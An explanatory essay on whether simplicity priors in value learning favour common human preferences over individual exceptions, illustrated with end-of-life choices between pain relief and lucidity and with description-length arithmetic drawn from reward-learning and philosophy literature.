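# Simplicity priors in value learning: does a short description of what humans want favour common preferences over individual exceptions?

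## What is a simplicity prior over human wants?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or judgements, so that an AI system can act on it. Evidence about any one person is limited, so many different accounts of their wants will fit it. A common way to choose among these accounts is a simplicity prior, a starting assumption that gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The worry for people with unusual wants is that "She wants what most people want" is shorter than "She wants what most people want, except in this one respect", so the prior may favour the first description before anyone has learned much about her.

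Sigmund Freud had an unusual want of this kind. Takla, Savulescu and colleagues (2021), in *General anaesthesia in end‐of‐life care*, recount that Freud, dying of throat cancer, refused analgesia and sedation because he preferred a clear head. According to Time's *The Last Days of Freud*, though, he accepted an occasional aspirin, and two days before his death he asked his doctor to sedate him, because what was left was "only torture" and no longer had any point. What should an AI system assume about pain relief for a patient who has Freud's earlier wish but can no longer speak, if it knows little more than the patient's age and diagnosis?

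The common default is the guess that a person has the preference most people have. Takla, Savulescu and colleagues (2021), in *British laypeople's attitudes towards gradual sedation, sedation to unconsciousness and euthanasia*, described a dying man in intense pain to 509 people in the UK and asked what they would choose if they or a family member were in his place. Of these, 86.0% chose gradually increased painkillers and 7.1% said no to them. Someone who assumes that the silent patient is like the 86% is applying the common default. Freud's wish is then an exception, a preference of one person or a small group that departs from the default.

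How exceptional this preference is depends a good deal on how the question is asked. Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, asked 1,430 older adults in Switzerland to choose between the best possible relief with reduced awareness and staying alert with less relief. Only 59.2% chose the relief, and about two in five put alertness first. The British question had mentioned reduced consciousness as a risk that grows with the dose, whereas the Swiss question presented a direct trade-off. The samples also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Individual patients can be just as hard to classify. Wegier, Varenbut and colleagues (2020), in *No thanks, I don’t want to see snakes again*, interviewed 31 people receiving palliative care at home in Toronto. One of them wanted to "have my wits about me" but, in the same interview,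 had come to accept some fogginess to dampen the pain.

Medical ethicists already debate a practical version of this choice. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews two proposals for predicting the wishes of patients who can no longer decide for themselves. One uses surveys of the population, matched by age, sex and similar traits. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would not respect the patient as an individual. The other, which Earp and colleagues defend, would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the particular patient.

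### Learning wants from actions and from comparisons

Most value learning represents wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function under which those actions would have been good choices. For example, if a patient turns down morphine every morning and spends the morning writing letters, a reward function that gives alertness a high number explains those choices well.

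The method needs the person to act more or less optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, object that people are often still finding out what suits them, as a patient in the first week on a new drug presumably is. They show that an observer can work out which action is best if the person's average shortfall from optimal behaviour shrinks towards zero over time. But they also prove that, under that assumption alone, no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of how much the person values each action, so the observer may never learn by how much the patient prefers alertness.

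Comparisons are the other main source of evidence. A person sees two options, A and B, and picks one. The machine then fits reward numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$ to many such picks with a noisy-choice formula:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's number is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The formula therefore allows for mistakes but makes them less likely as the gap grows. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) traces the formula to the Luce-Shepard choice rule, which economists and psychologists have used since the 1950s, and lists many studies that rely on it, including some on training language models from human feedback.

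A reward function describes what a person wants, but a model of the person also needs something that turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the planner, and they include in it all of the person's reasoning, errors and biases. A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, written p(R) = π. The noisy-choice formula is one such planner, but its errors are random, while human errors are often systematic. A mistake that someone makes every day looks a lot like a want, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes throw off any inference that assumes only noise.

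Even among noisy planners, the same choices imply different wants depending on which planner we assume. Knox and colleagues imagine two short clips of driving. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. If people judge clips by adding up the rewards inside them, they should prefer the first, because nothing bad has happened yet. If they judge by regret, meaning how far the driver fell short of the best available decisions, they should prefer the second. Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a simple driving-like grid task and found that the regret model predicted them better.

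### Why the data never settle it

Some of the remaining ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. For example, adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities given by the noisy-choice formula, because the formula depends only on the differences between rewards.

Other remaining ambiguities change what an AI should do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for all the reward functions that fit the evidence equally well. More feedback can shrink the set, but it may not be available in practice. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward function. They propose choosing the action whose worst case across the set is least bad.

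The problem is worse when the planner is also unknown. Suppose a patient refuses morphine all ten times it is offered. She may value a clear head above comfort, or she may badly want relief but refuse because of an exaggerated fear of addiction (some of the Toronto patients named addiction as a reason). Both explanations predict that she will refuse again, but they call for opposite responses from her doctor.

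Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent with two buttons. It presses the first until an outsider presses a switch, then presses the second until the switch is pressed again. Maybe the agent wants to press the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Maybe it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from an irksome obligation. Or maybe it is rational throughout, and its tastes change with the switch. The observer already knows the agent's complete algorithm, so watching it for longer would add no information.

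Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons would identify their reward function, up to differences that leave the best behaviour unchanged. But the assumption that people choose by regret is a planner, meaning a model of how people turn wants into choices, and it does not come from the comparisons. Something besides the data has to decide between pairs of planner and reward function that fit the comparisons equally well. Simplicity is the usual candidate, although Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it is not enough on its own.

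### Simplicity in bits

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Applying it mathematically requires a measure of simplicity, and the most general one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string and then halts. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a string of 10,000 bits that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program of 43 characters prints it, which is 344 bits at eight bits a character (Grünwald does not give this figure). If the string instead records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about as long as the string.

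A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis H whose description takes L(H) bits a probability of 2^(−L(H)). Each extra bit halves that probability, and ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold. These values can serve as probabilities because of Kraft's inequality, a standard result stated in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026): in a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1.

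A short hypothesis that fits nothing is no use, so the minimum description length principle also charges for the data. In its simplest version, the two-part code, the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to state the data D with the help of H. Grünwald sets this second term at −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the hypothesis made likely cost little. Minimising the total then amounts to maximising prior times likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. Reward learning already contains half of this. Knox and colleagues fit rewards by minimising the negative log probability of people's choices, and that quantity is L(D|H) in different units, though they do not put it that way. A simplicity prior adds the bill for describing the reward function and the planner.

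The patient who refused morphine ten times illustrates this, with invented numbers. Suppose the hypothesis "she decides by coin toss" takes 1 bit to state and each refusal takes another bit to encode, for a total of 11. Suppose "she always refuses" takes 4 bits to state. The refusals then add no bits, so the total is 4. This is 7 bits shorter, which favours "she always refuses" by odds of 128 to 1.

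The figure of 4 bits depends on the description language, however. In a language without a short phrase for constant refusal, the second hypothesis might take 15 bits, and the same ten refusals would then favour the coin toss by 4 bits, or 16 to 1. After twenty refusals, the coin toss takes 21 bits and is the longer description in both languages. Grünwald gives the general theorem that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the length of the data. The constant stops mattering with enough data, but Grünwald warns that with little data, the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

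That constant has no upper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the true planner and reward function are written as the single character "0" and every rival is enormously long. They add that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks, where the designer's choice of prior determines which weights count as short. This is a serious problem for human wants because there is nearly always little data about any one person. A language with a single term for "keeps a clear head no matter what" would give Freud's wish a short description.

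Kolmogorov complexity also has the drawback that no program can compute it for every string. Practical methods instead use narrower codes in which the shortest description can be found, but the choice of code is arbitrary in the same way.

### Three meanings of "what humans want"

Most confusion about simplicity and human wants comes from using one phrase with three meanings. The sentence "humans want relief more than alertness" can describe a pattern across people, which the Swiss survey supports at 59.2%. It can also be a claim about one person, and it was false of Freud for most of his illness. Or it can report a group decision, such as a hospital's single standing order for patients who cannot speak. The hospital could follow the majority, but it could also consider whether it is worse to leave a patient in pain or to take away a patient's last lucid week.

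Inferring what one patient wants from what most patients want is a prediction, which can be reasonable and still wrong. Deciding what the standing order should be also requires a view about fairness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) assigns that decision to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine differing preferences into one decision. It criticises current alignment methods for folding conflicting judgements into a single collective preference and obscuring how they resolved the conflict. A simplicity prior helps with guessing facts, so it can inform estimates of what most patients want and what a particular patient wants. It cannot justify the standing order, because the shortness of a description is not a reason to put one patient's comfort ahead of another's lucidity.

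None of the three is easy to specify. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that using humanity's aggregate preferences as a target for AI raises theoretical difficulties, and that even one person's preferences may be incomplete or not clearly comparable across time. Freud's long refusal and his request two days before he died illustrate the problem of comparing preferences across time. It is not obvious which of the two an AI should have learned as what he wanted.

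A well-known argument, the complexity-of-value thesis, holds that human wants are not simple. As Arbital's *Complexity of value* presents it, any goal good enough to program directly into an AI would have to contain a large amount of information. Arbital illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation. There is no evident way to reduce the items to one another. The thesis covers only goals that someone writes in by hand, so it leaves open that a short procedure for learning values from people could work.

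The thesis also constrains only the total length. A full account of what everyone wants might be very long, but "people in severe pain usually want less of it" would still take only one line and be true of most people. Arbital does not draw this inference, but it follows from how description lengths add up and is compatible with the thesis. The short part might not be good enough by itself. In Arbital's example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value, because the missing 50 bytes specified that a conscious being must experience the happiness.

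## Why would the shortest description favour what most people want?

Suppose an AI system keeps a model of what 1,000 patients want when they are in severe pain. It could store a separate entry for each patient, but if most entries would be the same, it is shorter to write the shared preference once and list the patients who differ. Each exception takes bits to identify the patient and describe what that patient wants instead, but it reduces the bits needed to encode the patient's choices. Yang and colleagues give the general rule for two-part codes that a parameter that takes more bits to describe must save correspondingly more bits on the data, or the shortest description leaves it out. The model therefore assigns the shared preference to any patient whose choices do not yet provide a large enough saving to justify an exception.

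Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed the saving from writing the shared part once in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010). One, timtyler, argued that a short directive, to have as many grandchildren as possible, approximates human values fairly closely. Another, SilasBarta, objected that describing human values takes much more than that. Timtyler answered that an approximation doesn't have to record which jam Jim likes best, and that most of the environment drops out of the description because people share it. SilasBarta replied that the directive would still fall perhaps 500 bits short of an accurate description. SilasBarta also argued that sharing shortens the message only if someone has already stored one person's values and wants to add a second person's, so it doesn't help to describe the first person or an aggregate of everyone.

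SilasBarta's distinction seems right, and it limits the argument. Simplicity favours the common preference only over descriptions that contain it and something more, and the common preference may itself need a very long description. Jim's jam also shows what an approximation loses, because description length does not distinguish a taste that hardly matters to Jim from one that matters enormously. Recording that Jim prefers strawberry takes about as many bits as recording that he would rather be in pain than confused.

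### What one exception costs

This example uses invented numbers and ordinary coding theory. Suppose the 1,000 patients repeatedly choose between more relief and more alertness, relief is the common default, and people choose against their own preference 10% of the time. Identifying one of the 1,000 patients takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits. Grünwald likewise uses log M bits to state which of M codes a message uses.

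Now one patient refuses relief. If the model gives her the default, it put the chance of this choice at 10%, and encoding the choice costs −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. If the model lists her as preferring alertness, it put the chance at 90%, and the cost is only 0.15 bits. The entry therefore saves

$$\log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.1} = \log_2 9 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}$$

on every refusal. It loses the same amount whenever she accepts relief, so only the net number of refusals counts. Three net refusals save 9.5 bits, which is not quite enough to pay for naming her. Four save 12.7 bits, and the entry goes in. Since she also makes mistakes 10% of the time, the AI would have to watch about five choices, on average, to see four net refusals.

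A simple reversal takes only 10 bits because "she wants the opposite" completes the entry. Freud's preference was more complicated, since he wanted a clear head, with an occasional aspirin, until nothing but torture was left. Suppose a goal like this takes 30 more bits to state, which is enough to pick one goal out of about a billion. The entry is then 40 bits long, and it takes 13 net contrary choices to justify it.

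Even 13 may be too few, because the complicated goal also has to compete with the simple reversal. A model that includes "she prefers alertness" already predicts the refusals, so more refusals will not offset the complicated goal's extra 30 bits. That would take ten choices on which the two descriptions disagree. Freud asked for sedation two days before he died, which left little time for ten such choices.

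The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If people go against their own preferences only 1% of the time, two contrary choices justify a simple reversal. At a 30% error rate it takes nine, and at 50% no number is enough, because the choices carry no information. Population size matters less than one might expect. Identifying one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits, which raises the threshold from four choices to eleven. A model that covers 1,000 different wants per person must also specify which want is reversed, which adds 10 bits and raises the threshold from four choices to seven.

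### Why a group of fifty gets a discount

Next, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients share the 30-bit goal. The model states the goal once, which takes 0.6 bits per member. Identifying the members also takes fewer bits per person. There are about 2^282 ways to choose 50 people from 1,000, so 282 bits identify the whole group, or 5.6 bits per member. (Naming them one by one would take 498 bits, because a list also records their order, which isn't needed.) The total is 6.2 bits per member. Two net contrary choices per member save 6.3 bits, just enough to offset this.

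| Exceptions in a model of 1,000 people | Bits per exceptional person | Net contrary choices needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a simple reversal | 10.0 | 4 |
| One person with a 30-bit goal | 40.0 | 13 |
| Fifty people with fifty different 30-bit goals | 35.6 | 12 |
| Fifty people who share one 30-bit goal | 6.2 | 2 |

(A complete code would also have to state how many exceptions there are. A number field of fixed length costs the same in every row, so it cancels out of the comparison.)

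The third row separates the effect of having many exceptions from the effect of their sharing a goal. Having many exceptions of any kind shortens the description of each one, but only by one choice per person if their wants have nothing in common. Nearly all of the reduction comes from sharing the goal. The fifty patients get it if they want the same thing and the model can describe that want in one phrase, even if they don't know one another or campaign for anything.

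Clustering data involves the same trade-off. In the method of *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025), each new cluster adds a fixed length to the description for its centre and makes every data point's cluster label slightly longer, but the points lie closer to their centres and need smaller corrections. The method chooses the number of clusters that minimises the total length. It writes out a point directly whenever that is shorter than approximating and correcting it, which limits the length of describing a very odd point. By analogy, the description of a very unusual person would be no longer than one written from scratch, without reference to the majority.

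By the same arithmetic, an unusual want lengthens the description most the first time it appears. The first patient with the 30-bit goal adds all 30 bits. Once the goal is in the model, the next patient who shares it adds only the bits needed to record that they share it. SilasBarta remarked that describing a second person takes little extra information once the first is stored. The same reasoning applies to exceptions, although SilasBarta did not make this extension.

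### A hot sauce that did not make the list

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a practical method that comes close to this example. The method compresses a dataset of people's choices between pairs of responses into a short "constitution" of plain-English principles. A language model then tries to reconstruct the original choices from the principles alone. The best constitution reproduces the largest percentage of choices with no more than a fixed number of principles.

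*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), which proposes improvements to the method, mentions that one generated principle was to pick the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The paper treats principles this specific as unfit for a constitution, and changes the prompt so that the language model generates more generalisable ones. This is sensible if the aim is to summarise the dataset, but the summary then leaves out the preference of the person who likes Sahawiq.

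A cap on the number of principles is harder on individual exceptions than a penalty for each bit of description. Under the penalty, anyone can get an entry by making enough contrary choices, whereas under a cap a principle about one person has to displace a principle about many. If 1,000 people contribute equal numbers of comparisons, a principle that affects only one of them can raise the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however consistent that person is.

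Even if an exception is included in the list of principles, it may still lose to the common preference. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that a flat list of principles is not a decision rule because it does not specify how the principles combine. When they applied the same principles with a language-model judge and with a majority vote, the two methods agreed only 73% of the time. In the example with 1,000 patients, an exception always overrides the default. But a constitution that contains both "relieve pain" and "respect a wish to stay alert" does not specify which takes priority, and under a majority vote the exception could lose to several principles that express the common preference.

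### The same sum in probabilities

Counting bits is Bayesian updating on a logarithmic scale, so the example also works in odds. The 9.97 bits for naming the patient correspond to prior odds of 1 to 1,000 that she is an exception. The probability of a refusal is 90% if she prefers alertness and 10% if she prefers relief, so each refusal multiplies the odds by nine. After three refusals the odds are 729 to 1,000, and the default is still more probable. After four they are 6,561 to 1,000, or about 6.6 to 1 in favour of the exception. This matches the bit count, in which treating her as an exception saves 12.7 bits on the four refusals and adds about 10 to name her.

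The two methods favour the same description, but they can lead to different behaviour. After three refusals, a system that keeps only the shortest description treats it as certain that she wants relief. After four, it treats it as certain that she wants alertness. A system that keeps the probabilities puts alertness at 42% after three refusals and 87% after four, so after three it still has good reason to ask her. Much of the harm that people fear from a simplicity prior might come from discarding the less probable description.

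Suppose every patient has made two choices. About 40 of the 50 group members (81%) will have refused relief both times, and so will nine or ten of the 950 other patients (1%), by mistake. A patient with two refusals therefore has roughly a four-in-five chance of belonging to the group. The prior that admits members after two choices also admits some patients who want relief, and for them the error is the opposite one, because their mistaken refusals are taken as what they want.

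### Wants that nobody tests

An exception is penalised only once. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) considers a learner that weights every description of a system by 2^(−length) and predicts with the whole mixture. If the true description has prior weight w, the learner's total log loss is at most log(1/w) bits more than that of the true description, however long the observation lasts. The paper concludes that the bias in the prior quickly vanishes with evidence. Over a patient's whole life, the limit is about 10 bits for the patient with a simple reversal and about 40 for the patient with the complicated goal.

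But the guarantee applies only to behaviour that the learner observes. A thousand breakfast orders don't change the odds between the two descriptions if both predict the same breakfasts, so the probability of the default about pain relief is still set by the prior. The learner often has no relevant behaviour to observe for wants about dying, emergencies or rare medical decisions, because the occasion may arise only once. An AI that acts on the default can also prevent further evidence, for example by sedating the patient after three refusals so that the patient can't refuse again.

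A person can also be an exception to their own past. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to switch goals with a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t, so a change of mind takes more bits to describe the longer the person has been consistent. Suppose Freud had turned down strong relief 999 times. A switch would then add about 10 bits to the description and, at a 10% error rate, shorten the description of a single contrary choice by only 3.17, so the shortest description would treat his request as a slip. But an explicit request to a doctor is much better evidence than an ordinary choice. If people make such a request by mistake only once in 1,000 times, a switch would shorten the description of that request alone by almost 10 bits.

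### What one human tells us about distant humans

So far the example has assumed that the learner has a short way to express the common preference. John Wentworth suggests why it might in *Alignment By Default*, using the idea of a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no predictable difference at a distance, because noise in the air wipes out the signal. The concept "tree" leaves them out and keeps what we can learn from one tree about far-away trees. Wentworth argues that "human" similarly summarises what we can learn from one human about far-away humans, and that values are one component of that summary.

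If this is right, then a system trained only to predict the world would learn what humans generally want as part of learning what humans are. Specifying the common default would then add very little to the length of the description, because the learner's model of the world would already contain it. The learner's summary of humans would omit an individual's departure from the default, since it tells us very little about people elsewhere. Wentworth doesn't draw this conclusion about atypical people, but it seems to follow.

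*Alignment By Default* gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values, but only about a 10% chance that the whole path would produce an aligned AI in the short term. Wentworth later narrowed the first claim. In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which had quoted the 70%, Wentworth explained that the figure was for the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. Wentworth was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. The narrower claim gives much less support to a default towards common preferences, because a learner could have excellent concepts of pain and lucidity without any built-in assumption about which of them people prefer.

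Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since made the theory more exact in *Natural Latents*. They require a natural summary of several things to meet two conditions. Any one of the things must be enough to work out the summary (redundancy), and once the summary is known, learning about one of the things must not help predict the others (mediation). The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions for well-separated portions of the gas. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two learners make the same predictions and one has a summary that meets both conditions, that summary is a function of whatever the other uses to explain how the same things are related. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem.

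One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples also applies to preferences, though they don't discuss them. Someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does it again. Unless the bias is very close to even, both batches will almost certainly have the same median. In the Swiss survey, 59.2% of people chose relief over alertness. Two random samples of 1,000 people from a population like that would almost certainly have the same majority, but a single person's answer would match it only 59% of the time. The majority preference is therefore a good natural summary of large groups, but it describes individuals poorly.

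The same conditions can also favour an individual's unusual want, if the learner is summarising different weeks of one patient's life. A steady wish for a clear head is visible in any of those weeks and explains why they resemble one another. So natural abstraction supports the common default when a learner compares people, and the exception when it compares one person's choices over time. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, distinguishes the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that this particular mathematics describes them. It also criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

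### Pattern and noise in one person's behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already connected wants with compression. His *Real Patterns* (1991) printed six pictures of 900 black or white dots each, all based on five black bars and blurred by different amounts of random noise. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the dots that break the pattern often takes fewer. By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

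The size of Dennett's pictures happens to be close to that of the patient example. Naming one stray dot out of 900 takes 9.8 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming the 225 strays one by one would cost about 2,200 bits, far more than copying the whole picture. Identifying them as a set costs about 725 bits, so the bars are still worth describing. (These figures are not Dennett's.)

Dennett argues that talk of beliefs and desires compresses human behaviour in the same way. You can easily predict that someone will duck when you throw a brick at them, but predicting it by tracing photons and neurotransmitters is practically impossible. However, Dennett has in mind patterns in individuals, such as "she thinks she should get her queen out early", which he expressly contrasts with statistical averages such as "Democrats tend to favor welfare programs". *Real Patterns* does not take the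 further step of applying the idea to a whole population, with people in place of dots.

A description of a pattern can list every exception, say only how common exceptions are, as in "bars with 25% noise", or ignore them, as in "bars". A model of what patients want has the same options. Listing every exception makes the description much longer, and ignoring them is risky, but adding "about 5% of patients want something else" takes only a few bits. This does not identify the 5%, but it stops the model from being certain about patients it knows little about, which would prevent some of the worst mistakes.

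Rival interpreters may also draw the line between pattern and noise in different places. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who both predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella well overall but disagree on particular cases. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his wrong prediction as noise, just as Brown did with some wrong guesses about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that both interpretations could remain compact and reliable in the long run, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the true account of her beliefs.

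A strict description-length rule would usually break the tie, because it adds the length of the pattern to the length needed to encode the noise and picks the smaller total. But it gives a missed suicide the same weight as a missed lobster if both were equally improbable under the model. Dennett lists the danger of errors among the considerations for choosing between a simple, noisy pattern and a complicated, accurate one, and that information has to come from outside the code.

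### Are there too many patterns?

A more radical objection is that any dataset splits into pattern and noise in indefinitely many ways, because you can subtract any pattern you like from the data and call the remainder noise. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that nothing makes some of these patterns real and others bogus, so if any pattern is real, all of them are. Sea-level data, for instance, contain an ellipsoid due to the earth's rotation, large hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and local variations due to tides, winds and currents. For someone interested in one of these patterns, the others are noise. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes a similar view of wants, that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

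The number of ways to split the data into a pattern and a remainder is not by itself a serious problem for a simplicity prior. An arbitrary pattern and its remainder each take about as many bits to write down as the data, so together they are about twice as long. Only a tiny fraction of splits are shorter than the data, and the prior can rank these by total length, at least once someone has fixed the description language.

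McAllister has a better argument against using economy of description as a test of what is real. Suppose a pattern with a genuine cause gives the shortest description of some dataset. Changing the other influences on the data, while leaving that cause as it is, can make a bogus pattern compress the new dataset better. The test's result therefore depends on those other influences, which have no bearing on whether the first pattern's cause exists.

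The same applies to the patient who has refused relief three times. In a model of 1,000 patients, treating her as an exception saves 9.5 bits in recording her refusals, but naming her takes 10 bits, so in the shortest description she wants relief. In a model of the 20 patients on her ward, naming her takes only 4.3 bits, so in the shortest description she wants to stay alert. Her choices and her reasons are the same in both cases, but the choice of which patients to include in the model changes what the AI concludes about her.

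I don't expect any refinement of the code to remove this dependence entirely, because a prior about one person has to be based on something, and here it is based on the other people in the dataset. The objection therefore defeats the idea that the shortest description reveals what she really wants. The description is still useful as a first guess that further choices can overturn.

McAllister also gives a reason to keep the remainder. Astronomers who studied the spectra of stars used to disregard the absorption lines caused by ozone in the earth's atmosphere, but Elizabeth Griffin later reanalysed the same spectra to find out how ozone levels varied during the twentieth century. In a model of what patients want, the choices that don't fit the common default are like the ozone lines. A system that deleted them as errors would also delete the evidence that could eventually have justified an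 exception.

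## Can simplicity tell an unusual want from a mistake?

The patient who refuses morphine every time a nurse offers it may have an unusual reward function and an ordinary planner, or an ordinary reward function and a planner distorted by fear of addiction. Naming her as an exception in a model of 1,000 patients takes about 10 bits under either explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general result about planners and reward functions that explains why description length is a poor guide here.

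Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy π, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her. It only has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. They call any such pair compatible with the policy.

### Every want fits some planner

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the patient's policy, π, and the pair will be compatible with her behaviour. So even complete knowledge of her behaviour cannot rule out that she wants comfort, or lucidity, or to be in as much pain as possible.

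This ambiguity is worse than the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning. A learner can remove much of the uncertainty about what a perfectly rational person wants by watching her in enough different environments. But if the learner doesn't know her planner, more environments don't necessarily help, because it can explain whatever she does in them by assuming a different planner.

The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the AI's regret, which is how far its policy falls short of the best one for the person. They use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the AI might choose, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Since every reward function is compatible with the patient's behaviour, the AI can't rule that one out.

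Results like this are common in learning theory and usually matter little in practice, because although nothing can be learned without assumptions, a simplicity prior is normally enough. The paper's surprising finding is that a simplicity prior is not enough in this case.

### Three short explanations and a minus sign

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. The last column applies them to the patient.

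| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and outputs π | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and refuses by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She would rather do anything other than what she does |

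Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra symbols. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. Any description of a compatible pair is therefore almost a description of the policy itself.

The proof needs a condition on the description language. Let K(p, R) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the operations that turn any compatible pair into each of the three degenerate ones, and F₄ the operation that flips the sign of both parts. A language is *c*-reasonable if

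$$\max_{(p,R),\,i}\; \big[K(F_i(p,R)) - K(p,R)\big] \le c$$

so that none of these operations ever adds more than *c* bits. The operations involve things like putting in a minus sign or searching for the largest of several numbers, which ordinary programming languages do in a few characters. In a *c*-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the shortest compatible pair. The theorem doesn't say how small *c* has to be. Armstrong and Mindermann ask only that it be "intuitively low enough".

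The sign flip gives the second result. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the negative pair predicts the same behaviour. The patient may want lucidity and be fairly good at getting it, or she may want confusion and be fairly good at avoiding it. In a *c*-reasonable language, the two descriptions differ in length by at most *c* bits.

Two pairs within *c* bits of each other can still differ in length. If the minus signs made the negative pair 5 bits longer, a simplicity prior would favour the positive pair by 32 to 1, and the learner would be 97% sure of the right sign. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the positive pair is shorter. Whatever the initial odds are, observing the patient never changes them, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. Even in the 5-bit example, the learner would always be left with a 3% chance that she wants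 the opposite of what she seems to want, which is uncomfortable when the decision is whether to sedate her.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some fixes. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the pair with zero reward, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two pairs also remain if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three, but a learner could then use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

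### Is the sensible explanation longer?

This result shows that bad explanations are short. To conclude that simplicity favours them over the good one, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the good one is longer. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational, and they argue that any reasonable pair is much longer than the minimum. They call this a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

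One argument is that human irrationality is intricate. In a well-known experiment, people looked at the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then affected what they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must specify how strong this anchoring effect is in every case, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about what was rational in a decision puzzle after hearing an argument. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour without finding one.

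A critic has replied that these arguments show only that the reasonable pair is complicated. The policy π is complicated too, since it comes from a human brain in a varied world, so the arguments would need to show that the reasonable pair is longer than the shortest program for π. The reasonable pair might itself be that shortest program. If so, the degenerate pairs would contain it as their way of generating π, and would be slightly longer.

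The critic also argues that the reasoning proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. The history of the universe splits into initial conditions and laws, much as a policy splits into a reward function and a planner. Here too, one degenerate split has empty initial conditions and a single law that lists every event. Another puts the whole history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are almost as short as the shortest description of the history, yet most people think Occam's razor can find the laws of physics.

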